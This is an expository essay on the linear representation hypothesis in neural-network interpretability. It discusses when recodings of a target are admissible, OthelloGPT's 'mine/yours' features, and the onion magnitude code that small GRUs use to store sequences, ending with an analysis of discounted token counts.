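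A similar problem arises in the philosophy of computation. As *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) explains, Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple model of a computing machine. His construction relabels the system's physical states after the fact. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) illustrates the argument with a rock. Someone could map the positions of its atoms onto the steps of any computation and even use the right mapping to display the correct image on a monitor. The usual reply is that a mapping has to work repeatedly and for all inputs, so a rock does not multiply just because a mapping made for the occasion has it "compute" 3 × 3 = 9 once.

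Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few assumptions, a researcher can match any neural network to any algorithm if the map between them is unrestricted.

### Conditions for an admissible recoding

Lee and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They require a claim of linearity to specify the model, the place in the model, the set of inputs and the feature, so that researchers can't escape a counterexample by redefining the feature afterwards. The feature consists of a function *y*(*x*) that gives the right answer for each input *x*, a measure of error and a tolerance ε. It is linearly represented if some matrix *W* and bias *b* keep the average error of *Wh*(*x*) + *b* at or below ε.

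This does not exclude the two tricks, because the hidden state *h*(*x*) is itself a function of the input, and so is a separate label for each state. Lee and colleagues even allow the activations of a sparse autoencoder as targets, although these come from the network under study. The target itself needs further restrictions. The following four conditions are a proposal, not an established standard. A recoding is admissible if:

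- a researcher can state it without using the network's weights or activations;
- a short, fixed rule recovers the original target from it;
- it does not need a separate label for every state;
- a linear probe trained to read it also works on states that were not in the training data.

"Mine" and "yours" meet all four. The rules of Othello are enough to define them. One comparison with the player to move recovers the colour, and it is the same for every square and game. The probes need 64 × 3 = 192 rows of weights, and they work on boards from new games. Nanda found the recoding by looking at neurons, which is allowed because the condition applies to how a researcher states a recoding, not how anyone discovers it.

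The hidden state fails the first condition, since finding its value for a new input requires running the network. But the condition should allow some constants estimated from the network. A formula with one or two fitted constants is still a hypothesis about the encoding, as long as the researcher fixes them before the final test. With hundreds of fitted constants, the recoding could be a copy of the network.

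The rule that recovers the original target must take few steps to run as well as few words to state. The rules of Othello fit on a page and turn any list of moves into a board. Someone could therefore restate the board as the list of moves and claim that a network that merely stores its input represents the board linearly. But recovering the board means replaying the whole game and flipping discs after every move, which is the same work OthelloGPT seemed to have done. A sensible standard is to compare the work left to the rule with the work of computing the target from the raw input. If the two are similar, the restatement has moved the computation from the network to the rule. No particular number of steps marks the limit, so some cases will be unclear.

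Even a very short recoding rule can do some of the computation in place of the network. A network that stores *a* and *b* encodes the pair (*a*, *c*) linearly after an admissible recoding, but it may never have computed *c*.

Giving every board state its own label fails because there are too many states. Each of the 64 squares can be black, white or empty, which gives 3⁶⁴, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰, boards, although not all of them can arise in play. A probe with one row per label would need a training example of every board. The second condition alone does not exclude such labels, because the rule for recovering the squares from a label could still be short. For example, the label could be a number whose base-3 digits give the contents of each square.

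The test on unseen states usually also rules out giving each state its own label, because a probe has no row for a label absent from its training data. In the two-bit example, suppose the training data contain only (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). A nearest-centroid probe with one label per state can't predict (1, 1), but separate probes for *a* and *b*, with their boundaries halfway between the nearest examples of the two classes, both classify it correctly. In a very small task, though, the training data may include every state, and then only the limit on labels rules out this relabeling.

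The choice of held-out data therefore matters. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the language model has to name the recipient. The maps matched networks perfectly on new sentences but failed when the names had not appeared in training, which a random split of the data would not have revealed.

| Restatement | Stated without weights | Short rule back | No label per state | Works on unseen states |
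|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour as "mine" or "yours", plus the player to move | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weekday as cosine and sine | yes | yes | yes | some evidence |
| The hidden state itself | no | usually not | yes | yes |
| One label for each board | yes | yes | no | no |
| The board as the list of moves | yes | no | yes | depends on the network |

Restating the weekday as coordinates on a circle is allowed because the period of seven comes from the calendar and a short rule converts an angle into a day. Unlike seven separate classes, the coordinates also predict where an unfamiliar case should lie. Engels and colleagues found phrases that lie between Monday and Tuesday on the circle, which is limited evidence for such predictions. A stricter test would be to fit the circle on six days and predict the position of the seventh.

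Neuroscientists hold a compatible view about maps between brain data and models. *Beyond linear regression* (2022) explains that researchers comparing whole sets of features require linear maps mainly to limit the possible transformations. A nonlinear map is also acceptable if it expresses a well-specified hypothesis.

### Whether any variable is natural

The conditions exclude the tricks, but they do not select a single correct target. In Othello, colour and "mine" are allowed restatements of each other once the player to move is known. Someone drawing the board will prefer colour, while someone looking for a legal move will prefer "mine". According to the objection, a "natural" variable is just one that suits the researcher's purpose.

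Work on causal models gives this objection some support. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) states that "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables", although it holds that good reasons can make the choice less arbitrary. In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021), the quality of an abstraction depends on the questions someone asks of it. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* tries to base general criteria for choosing variables on the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. Such criteria can justify choosing a variable, but they don't show that a network uses it.

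*Natural Latents* (2025) attempts a definition that does not depend on anyone's purposes. It looks for a hidden variable that explains the dependence between observable quantities and can be estimated from any of several parts of the data. The bias of a coin tossed many times roughly qualifies. Once the bias is known, seeing one toss does not help predict another, and any large group of tosses is enough to estimate the bias. Two observers who describe the world differently can translate such variables into each other's terms. The paper also gives reasons to expect that systems with limited capacity will often represent these variables.

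Researchers could use this approach to decide which information to look for in a network, but not how to write that information down, because a one-to-one recoding carries the same information and meets the same conditions. For example, the approach can't distinguish between colour and "mine" when each is paired with the player to move.

The network's later computation is a more independent standard, because the researcher chooses the question but not which differences in the hidden state change the output. Geiger and colleagues give an example of two circuits that carry the same information but use it differently. Both circuits receive four bits as two pairs and output "yes" if the bits match in both pairs or in neither.

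One circuit computes *B*₁, whether the first two bits match, and *B*₂, whether the last two match, and then compares *B*₁ with *B*₂. The other computes *D*₁, which equals *B*₁, and *D*₂, which is the final answer, and copies *D*₂ to the output. Anyone who knows *D*₁ and *D*₂ can recover *B*₂ by checking whether *D*₁ equals *D*₂, so the two descriptions are one-to-one recodings of each other. But changing *B*₁ in the first circuit reverses the answer, while changing *D*₁ in the second has no effect. To imitate a change to *B*₁ in the second circuit, a researcher has to change *D*₁ and also replace the function that computes *D*₂.

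In OthelloGPT, adding a fixed vector can change a disc from "yours" to "mine", but a vector that changed white to black would have to reverse its sign on every turn. So "mine" is a better description than "black" of what the later layers read, even if the researcher is interested in color.

It also meets three criteria, which Geiger and colleagues take from Harding, for when part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the thing. After an intervention, the hidden state encodes the wrong board, and the network predicts moves that are legal on that board.

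This standard can give more than one answer, because different circuits in one network may read different variables, as with the features for elephants and furriness. Interventions may also fail to decide between descriptions. *Green and grue causal variables* extends a result by Spirtes, who showed that two sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) cites a two-variable example by Eberhardt in which the right choice may remain open even when interventions are possible. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2016) complains more broadly that accounts of explanation based on interventions place no effective constraints on their variables.

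Researchers can constrain which restatements of the target are allowed by limiting how they intervene on the hidden state. The next step of the computation usually begins by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, so the architecture gives directions and subspaces a role that the researcher did not choose. If researchers may change the hidden state through any function they like, they can build the answer into the function. How the network later uses the hidden state is an independent standard only when they fix a simple intervention in advance, such as adding one vector or swapping one subspace.

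## How small recurrent networks store a sequence by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) tried swapping subspaces and adding vectors in recurrent networks that had learned to repeat a list of random tokens. In the smallest networks, swapping subspaces almost never changed the output as predicted, but adding a vector usually did, as long as its size depended on the token's position in the list. They concluded that these networks mark position by magnitude, and called the code an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

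### The repeat task

In the repeat task, a network reads a list of one to nine random tokens from a set of 30, followed by a start marker. It must then output the same tokens in the same order. It decodes autoregressively, producing one token at a time and taking each output as its next input. For the list *c*, *a*, *c*, *b*, it should output *c*, receive *c* as input, output *a*, receive *a*, and so on.

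When the list ends, the network's single hidden state has to contain the whole list. Csordás and colleagues varied the size of this state from 48 to 1,024 numbers. They trained five networks of each size on a million random lists and tested them on 5,000 lists that were not in the training data. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right. The networks with 48 numbers repeated 95% of the lists correctly, those with 64 repeated 97%, and the larger ones made almost no mistakes.

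A list of nine tokens carries about 44 bits of information, which 48 numbers can easily hold, so even the smallest networks had room for it. The open question was how they encoded the list.

### Gates that close gradually

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), a design from 2014. The researchers preferred them to the more common LSTM, another recurrent design, because a GRU has one state to intervene on and an LSTM has two. At each step, a GRU combines its previous hidden state *h*ₜ₋₁ with the vector *x*ₜ for the new token:

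- *z*ₜ = σ(*W*₁*x*ₜ + *U*₁*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₁)
- *r*ₜ = σ(*W*₂*x*ₜ + *U*₂*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₂)
- *u*ₜ = tanh(*W*₃*x*ₜ + *U*₃(*r*ₜ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁) + *b*₃)
- *h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ ⊙ *u*ₜ

The function σ squeezes each number into the range 0 to 1, tanh squeezes it into the range −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The vector *u*ₜ is the candidate, the new content that might enter the state. The reset gate *r*ₜ controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate, and the update gate *z*ₜ controls how much of the candidate goes into the new state. The candidate replaces the old value where the update gate is 1, and the old value stays where the gate is 0. A linear layer followed by softmax turns the state into an output, as a linear probe does.

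Csordás and colleagues plotted the update gates of a large and a small network. In the network with 1,024 numbers, the gate for each number closed sharply at some position in the list and froze the value there, so different numbers held different positions. In the network with 64 numbers, all the gates closed gradually and together.

Gates that close in this way can give the earliest token the most weight. For simplicity, suppose each candidate depends only on the current token. A token then enters the state with a weight equal to the update gate at that step, and every later step multiplies this weight by 1 minus that step's gate. The table shows these weights for a list of four tokens, first with a gate that stays half open and then with an invented gate that closes.

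| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight in the final state | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Closing gate | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Weight in the final state | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The constant gate gives the newest token the largest weight. With the closing gate, the first token has the largest weight, and each later weight is 0.4 times the one before. This order suits the repeat task, in which the network has to output the first token first.

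### Peeling off the layers

To make the idea concrete, Csordás and colleagues built a toy model whose state is a weighted sum of token vectors. The first token enters at full size, and each later token enters at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. For the list *c*, *a*, *c*, *b*, the weights are 1, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064. Both occurrences of *c* use the same vector, so they add up:

*h* = *c* + 0.4*a* + 0.16*c* + 0.064*b* = 1.16*c* + 0.4*a* + 0.064*b*

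Suppose that the token vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, which is possible for 30 tokens even in 48 dimensions. The output layer can then score each token by how much of its vector the state contains, and the highest score wins. Once the output begins, the scale restarts at −1 and shrinks by the same factor. Each token that comes back as input therefore subtracts one layer:

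| State | Output | Subtracted after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16*c* + 0.4*a* + 0.064*b* | *c* | 1*c* |
| 0.16*c* + 0.4*a* + 0.064*b* | *a* | 0.4*a* |
| 0.16*c* + 0.064*b* | *c* | 0.16*c* |
| 0.064*b* | *b* | 0.064*b* |

The procedure handles the repeated token without difficulty. Subtracting the first *c* leaves 0.16*c*, which is exactly the layer that the third position added.

This encoding works only if each token's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the tokens after it. Let the decay factor be γ. In the worst case, every token after the first is the same, and their weights add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which approaches γ/(1 − γ) as the list gets longer. This sum has to stay below 1, the weight of the first token. With γ = 0.4, it never exceeds 0.67. With γ = 0.6, the list *c*, *a*, *a*, *a* gives *c* a weight of 1 and *a* a weight of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176, so the model would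 output *a* first. For the encoding to work on lists of any length, γ can be at most 0.5. At exactly 0.5, a list of nine tokens would still be decoded correctly, but in the worst case the first token's weight would exceed the total of the others by only 0.004, and a little noise could reverse the order.

Csordás and colleagues fixed the decay at 0.4 and trained only the toy model's token vectors and output layer. All five trained copies repeated every validation list correctly.

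A linear probe on the toy model's state can read the first token but not the second. For lists of two tokens, each *a* or *b*, the amount of *a* in the state is 1.4 for *aa*, 1 for *ab*, 0.4 for *ba* and 0 for *bb*. The amount of *b* is always 1.4 minus this number, so a linear probe can only apply a threshold to the amount of *a*. A threshold of 0.7 identifies the first token, which is *a* above it and *b* below it. But the second token alternates between *a* and *b* as the amount of *a* falls from 1.4 to 0, so no single threshold can identify it.

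### Looking for one subspace per position

The researchers' first hypothesis, before the onion code, was that a network gives each position in the list its own subspace, as the linear representation hypothesis would suggest. If so, a subspace swap should be able to change one position without affecting the others.

To test this, the researchers took a list such as *b*, *d*, *a*, *c* and made two altered copies. The first had random tokens at some positions, for example 1 and 3, and the second had random tokens at all the others, here 2 and 4. The network read both copies, and the researchers then replaced the values in the first hidden state's subspaces for positions 1 and 3 with those from the second. If each position has its own subspace, the network should now output *b*, *d*, *a*, *c*, which neither copy would produce by itself.

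Nobody knows in advance where such subspaces lie, so the researchers used a learned version of the subspace swap called distributed alignment search. The method rotates the hidden state into new coordinates and swaps some of them between the two inputs. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the network's outputs match the predicted ones as often as possible. The method can find subspaces at an angle to the original coordinates, but the rotation can't bend or stretch the space.

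In the version Lee and colleagues write out, the researcher chooses the number of coordinates in the subspace beforehand. Csordás and colleagues let training assign each coordinate to one position or to none. Every list has a first token but few have a ninth, so a network might devote more coordinates to early positions. It might also need some coordinates for other information, such as the list's length.

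The single-token swap succeeded in the largest networks and failed in the small ones. The table shows how often the whole output was correct after each of the three interventions.

| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap of single tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Swap of neighbouring pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
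| Addition of a scaled vector | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

### Pairs of neighbouring tokens

The researchers then changed the target, much as Nanda had done for Othello. Their second hypothesis was that the networks store pairs of neighbouring tokens. The list *c*, *a*, *c*, *b* becomes (*c*, *a*), (*a*, *c*), (*c*, *b*), which is enough to recover the original list.

Storing pairs makes sense for a network that receives its own outputs, because it can find the pair that begins with the current input and output the second member. In this list, however, *c* begins two pairs, so the network needs another mechanism to choose between *a* and *b*. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that pairs alone don't explain their results, since their networks do repeat lists in which a token occurs twice.

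Changing one token in the middle of the list alters two pairs, so the swap has to replace both. The copied pairs fit only if the neighbouring tokens are the same in the two lists. The researchers changed only one token at a time, because changing several would have replaced most of the hidden state and made the test too easy.

Changing the target from single tokens to pairs raised accuracy in the middle of the size range. At size 256, accuracy rose from 0.18 to 0.97, so these networks do seem to encode pairs linearly. At sizes 48 and 64, accuracy for pairs was still only 0.01.

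Networks of size 128 are harder to classify. The paper's introduction counts them among the larger networks that store tokens in linear subspaces for each position, but the single-token swap worked in only 1% of cases and the pair swap in 54%. These networks may use a mixture of codes, or a linear code for some other variable.

### Adding a vector of the right size

The gradually closing gates suggested the third hypothesis, that the smallest networks mark position by magnitude. In the toy model, replacing the second token *a* with *d* means adding 0.4(*d* − *a*):

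1.16*c* + 0.4*a* + 0.064*b* + 0.4(*d* − *a*) = 1.16*c* + 0.4*d* + 0.064*b*

Replacing the first token would require the same vector at full size.

For the trained networks, Csordás and colleagues had to learn both the token vectors and the scales. To replace the old token at position *j* with a new one, they changed the hidden state to

*h*′ = *h* + *s*ⱼ ⊙ (*e*_new − *e*_old), with *s*ⱼ = *g*γʲ + β*j* + *b*.

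Each token has one vector *e*, which is the same at every position. The scale *s*ⱼ has a separate value for each number in the hidden state and combines an exponential term with a linear one. Training sets the token vectors, *g*, γ, β and *b*, and again leaves the network unchanged.

At size 64, this intervention produced the right list in 87% of cases. Its advantage over the swap does not come from having many more adjustable parameters. It has 34 × 64 = 2,176 learned numbers, while a rotation in 64 dimensions has 2,016 independent angles, and the swap also allows a choice of how to assign the coordinates.

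As a control, the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, and accuracy dropped to 21%. This removes the exponential decay but not every effect of position, because the term β*j* still changes the scale by the same amount at each step. The control therefore shows that an exponential scale fits much better than a straight line with a fixed slope. A further control that ignored position altogether would have been useful.

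The toy model also explains why the swaps would fail on an onion code. Changing the first token from *a* to *d* moves the state by *d* − *a*, and changing the second moves it by 0.4(*d* − *a*). The two changes lie along the same line, so any subspace that contains one contains the other. A swap meant for the second position would also carry over part of the first position.

### Reading the sequence

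Probes on the final hidden state gave a similar result. The linear and MLP probes had to produce all the tokens at once. The linear probe computed 30 scores for each of nine positions, or 270 in total.

The researchers also designed an onion probe, which works like the toy model. A small MLP predicts the dominant token, the probe subtracts that token's learned vector, scaled for the first position, and the MLP predicts the next token from the remainder. The MLP rescales the vector to a standard size before each prediction. Rescaling isn't strictly necessary, but it made training much faster, probably because the later layers of the onion representation have such small magnitudes.

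Two more probes were GRUs that started from the stored state and decoded the list step by step. Only one received its own outputs as input, as the original network did.

The most informative comparison is with a second group of networks, which Csordás and colleagues trained without feedback. During the output phase, these networks received only a blank padding token at every step, so nothing in the input told them which token they had just produced. At size 64, they still learned to repeat the lists almost perfectly. The probes achieved the following accuracies on the two kinds of network at that size:

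| Probe | Network trained with feedback | Network trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| MLP | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| GRU without feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| GRU with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Onion probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |

In Othello, an MLP probe succeeded where the linear probe failed. Here, both failed on the networks trained with feedback, although the GRU probe with feedback shows that the state contained nearly every list in full. An onion code would explain these failures, because a probe has to identify the first four tokens and subtract them at the right scales before it can read the fifth. A step-by-step decoder can do this with one subtraction per step, but the MLP has to do the equivalent in a single pass.

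Csordás and colleagues conclude that an onion code is "impossible to decode" without feedback. This is too strong, since the GRU probe without feedback still recovered a quarter of the lists at size 64 and 86% at size 128, where the linear probe recovered only 31%. In principle, a decoder could also identify each token internally and subtract it without receiving the token as input. The results show that probes of this kind had difficulty learning to do so.

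### Why feedback matters

Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion code to a shortage of directions. A network that gives every combination of token and position its own direction needs 30 × 9 = 270 directions, far more than the 64 dimensions available. (The paper gives the number as 300, which would be right for ten positions.) An onion code needs only 30 directions, which it reuses at different scales.

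The same count appears in work on networks that must reproduce each input after a fixed delay. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a network with *d* features and a delay of τ steps must keep track of *d*(τ + 1) combinations of feature and age. With 30 features and a delay of eight steps, the count is again 270. A trained network may drop some features to save space, but this would not work in the repeat task, where every token matters.

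However, a shortage of directions can't be the whole explanation. The networks trained without feedback also had 64 dimensions, and a linear probe decoded 89% of their lists in full. They didn't need 270 perpendicular directions. A linear classifier can tell 30 tokens apart in seven dimensions if their vectors are well spread out, so 63 dimensions would be enough for all nine positions.

So the small networks with feedback could have used a largely linear code, but they learned the onion code instead. Feedback makes the onion code practical because each output returns as input just when the network needs to subtract it. Without feedback, a network has to move through the list in some other way. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes one linear solution, in which each item occupies its own subspace and every step shifts all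 the items along by one, so that the next item always moves into the subspace that produces the output.

### How much the failures prove

The success of the onion intervention is only limited evidence that a network stores a sequence by magnitude, because the intervention also works on networks with linear codes. At size 1,024, it succeeded in 94% of cases, even though the single-token swap had found a separate subspace for each position. The onion probe has the same weakness, since it read 96% of the lists from the networks of size 64 trained without feedback, where a linear probe did nearly as well.

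This happens because the intervention may use a different decay for each number in the hidden state. Suppose that two numbers both receive the same feature of each token, *x*₁ for the first token and *x*₂ for the second. One number fades slowly with position and the other quickly:

*h*₁ = *x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂ and *h*₂ = *x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂

The onion formula describes this code exactly, but a linear readout can still recover both tokens' features, since *h*₁ − *h*₂ = 0.8*x*₂ and (9*h*₂ − *h*₁)/8 = *x*₁. Linear methods fail on this code only when the decay rates are too similar or too few to separate all the positions. Csordás and colleagues give a related explanation for the large networks. All their networks start with open gates and close them in order, and a mixture of different decay rates can approximate even a sharp closing well enough.

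The case for a nonlinear code therefore rests mainly on the failure of the linear methods at sizes 48 and 64. Those failures could mean that there was no linear code to find or that the methods were too weak to find it. The networks without feedback serve as a control. At size 64, the pair swap succeeded on them in 95% of cases, so it can find linear codes in a state that small. The onion intervention reached only 41% on these networks, compared with 87% on the networks trained with feedback. Size 64 is the only size at which the three interventions together clearly distinguish the two kinds of network.

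In Csordás and colleagues' results, the pair swap succeeded only 18% of the time on the networks without feedback at size 48, although they write that it succeeded at all sizes. These networks also repeated only 88% of the lists correctly. Without a working control at this size, the failure of the swaps on the networks with feedback could still reflect a weakness of the method.

The interventions also differed in difficulty. The single-token swap changed about half of the positions at once, while the onion intervention changed one. The pair swap is the fairer comparison because it also changed one token at a time. Even so, the swaps had to take the new values from another hidden state, while the onion intervention used the names of the old and new tokens and vectors learned for the purpose. Its success shows that a researcher can write a token into the state in this form, but not that the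 network represents the token with exactly the same vector at every position.

The researchers tested the linear methods with only two targets, single tokens and neighbouring pairs. They did not try others that keep all the information about the list, such as discounted token counts, which sum each token's occurrences, weighted by position. The failures at size 64 are strong evidence against these two targets, but another target might still make the encoding linear.

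Scoring whole lists also hides partial success. A linear probe accuracy of 0.01 must be for whole lists, because guessing a single token would score 0.03. Almost all the test lists had at least four tokens, because a million random training lists include nearly every possible shorter list. A probe that always read the first token of a four-token list correctly and guessed the other three would get only one list in 27,000 completely right.

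The first token seems to be linearly readable, because the networks' linear output layer has to pick it out after the start marker. A network that repeats 97% of the lists correctly must get the first token right at least that often. The probes read the state just before the marker, so this doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can find the token there, but in the toy model the first token can be read from the stored state. Separate scores for each position would settle the question. If the networks use an onion code, the linear probe should do well on the first token and much worse on later ones.

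The experiments also leave the peeling largely untested in the trained GRUs. The researchers altered the state at the end of the list and looked at the final output, but did not measure what the network subtracts when each output token is fed back. Feeding back a wrong token would be a simple test. If the toy model first outputs *c* but receives *d* as its next input, it subtracts *d* and leaves 1.16*c*, so it should output *c* again.

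### Limits and replication

Csordás and colleagues describe onion codes as suited to reading a list in order or in reverse, but not as a general form of memory. A network that needed the sixth token first would have to remove five layers. The researchers don't know whether such codes help with more complex tasks.

Numerical precision sets another limit. In the toy model, the ninth token has a weight of 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. The 16-bit number format the researchers mention represents numbers just above 1 in steps of about 0.008, so a single number could not store both the first and ninth layers. Yet the trained networks learned onion codes easily in this format. The researchers suggest that many numbers in the state may store the same information with different rounding errors, but they do not establish the code's capacity.

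The researchers tested only GRUs. They suspect that LSTMs would benefit from the same code, and they see reasons to expect it in transformers and in state-space models, a newer family of recurrent designs. The onion code was also the only explanation that worked in the smallest networks, while larger ones had linear codes. Language models are much larger, but the researchers argue that they may face similar pressure to compress because they have to fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small residual stream. This is a reason to look for similar codes in language models, but the experiments provide no evidence about whether they exist there. The feedback result fits transformers in one respect, since language models also receive their own outputs as input. But a transformer can attend to its earlier hidden states, so it doesn't have to pack a whole list into one vector.

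*Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) found that recurrent networks, including GRUs and LSTMs, kept objects in separate "chronological memory subspaces" during the N-back task, in which a network compares the current object with one from a fixed number of steps earlier. This doesn't contradict the onion result, because the task requires the network to access an object of a particular age without first removing the earlier ones in order.

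No independent replication of the onion code has been found. Lee and colleagues' September 2026 survey cites only the original paper, but it covers only work that explicitly discusses the linear representation hypothesis, so it could have missed a replication elsewhere. The original source code is public and the networks are tiny by current standards, so repeating the experiment with a score for each position would take little work or compute.

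## Whether the magnitude code is linear in some other variable

Csordás and colleagues tried single tokens and neighbouring pairs as targets on the smallest networks, and linear methods failed on both. The equations of their toy model imply that it encodes a third target, the discounted token counts, linearly. Nobody seems to have published this argument or tested it on the trained networks.

### Discounted token counts

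A token's discounted count is the sum of the weights of all the positions where it occurs. In the list *c*, *a*, *c*, *b*, with a decay of 0.4, the counts of *c*, *a* and *b* are 1.16, 0.4 and 0.064, and the other 27 tokens have a count of zero. These are the same numbers that multiply the token vectors in the toy model's hidden state. For any list,

*h* = *n*₁*e*₁ + *n*₂*e*₂ + … + *n*₃₀*e*₃₀,

where *e*₁ is the vector for token 1 and *n*₁ is its discounted count. If *E* is the matrix with the 30 token vectors as its columns, this is *h* = *En*.

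A linear probe can reverse this step exactly if no token vector is a weighted sum of the others. The matrix (*E*ᵀ*E*)⁻¹*E*ᵀ then turns the hidden state back into the 30 counts. Thirty vectors can meet this condition in any space of at least 30 dimensions, so 48 or 64 dimensions are enough.

The counts also keep all the information about the list. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *A Fixed-Size Encoding Method for Variable-Length Sequences*, used the same kind of count to feed text into language models, but they discounted earlier words instead of later ones. With a discount factor of α, the list *A*, *B*, *C* becomes (α², α, 1). They prove that the counts identify the list whenever α is at most 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the counts still identify every list up to a given length, except at a finite number of values of α. One exception is about 0.618, where α + α² = 1. At that value, the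 toy model gives each token a count of 1 for both *a*, *b*, *b* and *b*, *a*, *a*, so no decoder could tell the two lists apart.

With a decay of 0.4, the peeling procedure recovers the list from the 30 counts just as it does from the hidden state.

Counts relate to positions as a number's value relates to its digits. If the decay were 0.1, the list *c*, *a*, *c*, *b* would give *c* a count of 1.010, *a* a count of 0.100 and *b* a count of 0.001, and the digits would show where each token occurs. The token at position 3 would be the one whose count has a 1 as its third digit. As with three bits packed into one number, a linear probe can read the value but not its later digits. A decay of 0.4 doesn't produce such tidy digits, but the counts still contain the positions in a form that a linear probe can't read.

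### Two tokens and two positions

The smallest case has two tokens, *a* and *b*, and lists of length two. The table gives the count of *a* and the answers to three yes-or-no questions.

| List | Count of *a* | First token is *a* | Second token is *a* | Tokens match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 1.4 | yes | yes | yes |
| *ab* | 1.0 | yes | no | no |
| *ba* | 0.4 | no | yes | no |
| *bb* | 0 | no | no | yes |

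The four hidden states lie on one line, which a linear probe can cut at only one point. As the previous section explained, one cut can separate the states by their first token but not by their second. It also can't separate the states whose tokens match from those whose tokens differ, because the answer changes twice along the line.

Suppose we restate the list as two other yes-or-no variables. Each of the four lists needs a different combination of answers, so each variable must be "yes" for two lists and "no" for the other two. Apart from exchanging "yes" and "no", there are only three ways to divide four lists like this, and they are the three columns in the table. Any restatement uses two different columns, so at least one of its variables is unreadable. When a network stores two bits as two separate numbers, a linear probe can read both variables in 8 of the 24 possible restatements.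 In the onion code, it can't do so in any of them, so the Othello remedy of finding a better pair of binary variables can't work.

The same difficulty arises with longer lists and more tokens. If only the first position and any one later position vary, and each contains either *a* or *b*, the four possible states again lie on one line in the order *bb*, *ba*, *ab*, *aa*. To read the later position, a linear probe would have to score *b* higher in the first state, *a* in the second, *b* in the third and *a* in the fourth. The difference between the two scores would have to change sign three times along the line, but a linear function can change sign only once. In the toy model, therefore, no linear probe can read any position except the first without errors.

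This proof does not apply to the count of *a* because the count is not a yes-or-no variable. Its four values have the same order and relative spacing as the states, so a linear probe can output them exactly.

### The case for the count as a target

The count easily meets three of the proposed conditions for an admissible recoding. A researcher can state it in one line, using nothing from the network's weights except one constant for the decay. It uses 30 numbers to describe about 20 trillion possible lists of nine tokens, so it does not give every list its own label. In the toy model, a map fitted on some lists also works on new ones, as long as every token appears somewhere in the training lists.

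The discounted count is also a familiar quantity, and it was not invented to defend the linear representation hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues tested their version on a standard collection of text with about a million words. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A simple network that saw only the previous word scored 176, and one that received the discounted counts of all the words so far scored 116. Recurrent networks from earlier work scored 123 and 117. *A FOFE-based Local Detection Approach for Named Entity Recognition and Mention Detection* (2016) reused the method to find names in text. Psychologists use the term "primacy gradient" for a memory in which earlier items are stronger.

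The toy model's decoder gives a further reason to accept the count as the variable. When the token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the scores in the output layer can equal the counts. The decoder reads the token at position 3 only after subtracting the two tokens before it. If the right variable is the one that the later computation reads, the count is a better candidate than the token at each position.

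### The case against it

The decay rate comes from the network. The researchers set it to 0.4 in the toy model, but for a trained network someone has to estimate it from the hidden states. Fitting one constant is a small concession, though it becomes a larger one if each number in the network's state requires a different constant.

The rule for recovering the tokens from the counts is a more serious problem. It takes up to nine rounds of comparing and subtracting, which the linear probe could not do. For a restatement to be fair, its rule should require less computation than getting the target from the raw input. The count fails this standard, because the raw input in the repeat task is the list itself, and finding its third token takes a single step. One could reply that the standard suits networks that compute something, as OthelloGPT does, and that a network that only has to remember its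 input has no computation to leave undone. But such a network still has to store the tokens in a readable form, and the count leaves part of the reading to the rule.

A third objection is that most values of the count have no meaning. Suppose a researcher adds 0.2*a* to the state for *c*, *a*, *c*, *b*, which raises the count of *a* from 0.4 to 0.6. No list gives *a* a count of 0.6. The toy model still outputs *c* and then *a*. But after it subtracts 0.4*a*, *a* still has 0.2 and *c* has only 0.16, so it outputs *a* again, followed by *c*. The full output is *c*, *a*, *a*, *c*, so a small increase in one count has changed the third and fourth tokens. On the weekday circle, by contrast, points between Monday and Tuesday correspond to phrases such as "very late on Monday".

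The count is a fair description of what the toy model stores, but it does not replace the original target, because recovering the third token still requires a nonlinear step. Knowing the counts only clarifies what that step must do. Lee and colleagues list the onion code as a counterexample specifically for the feature "token position", so it would stay on their list even if it were linear in the counts.

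### The five properties of linearity

The toy model's code passes some tests of linearity and fails others, and the result sometimes depends on the target.

| Property | Token at each position | Discounted counts |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | first position only | yes |
| Additive | yes | yes |
| Scales | no | in size, but not in meaning |
| Swappable | no | only all together |
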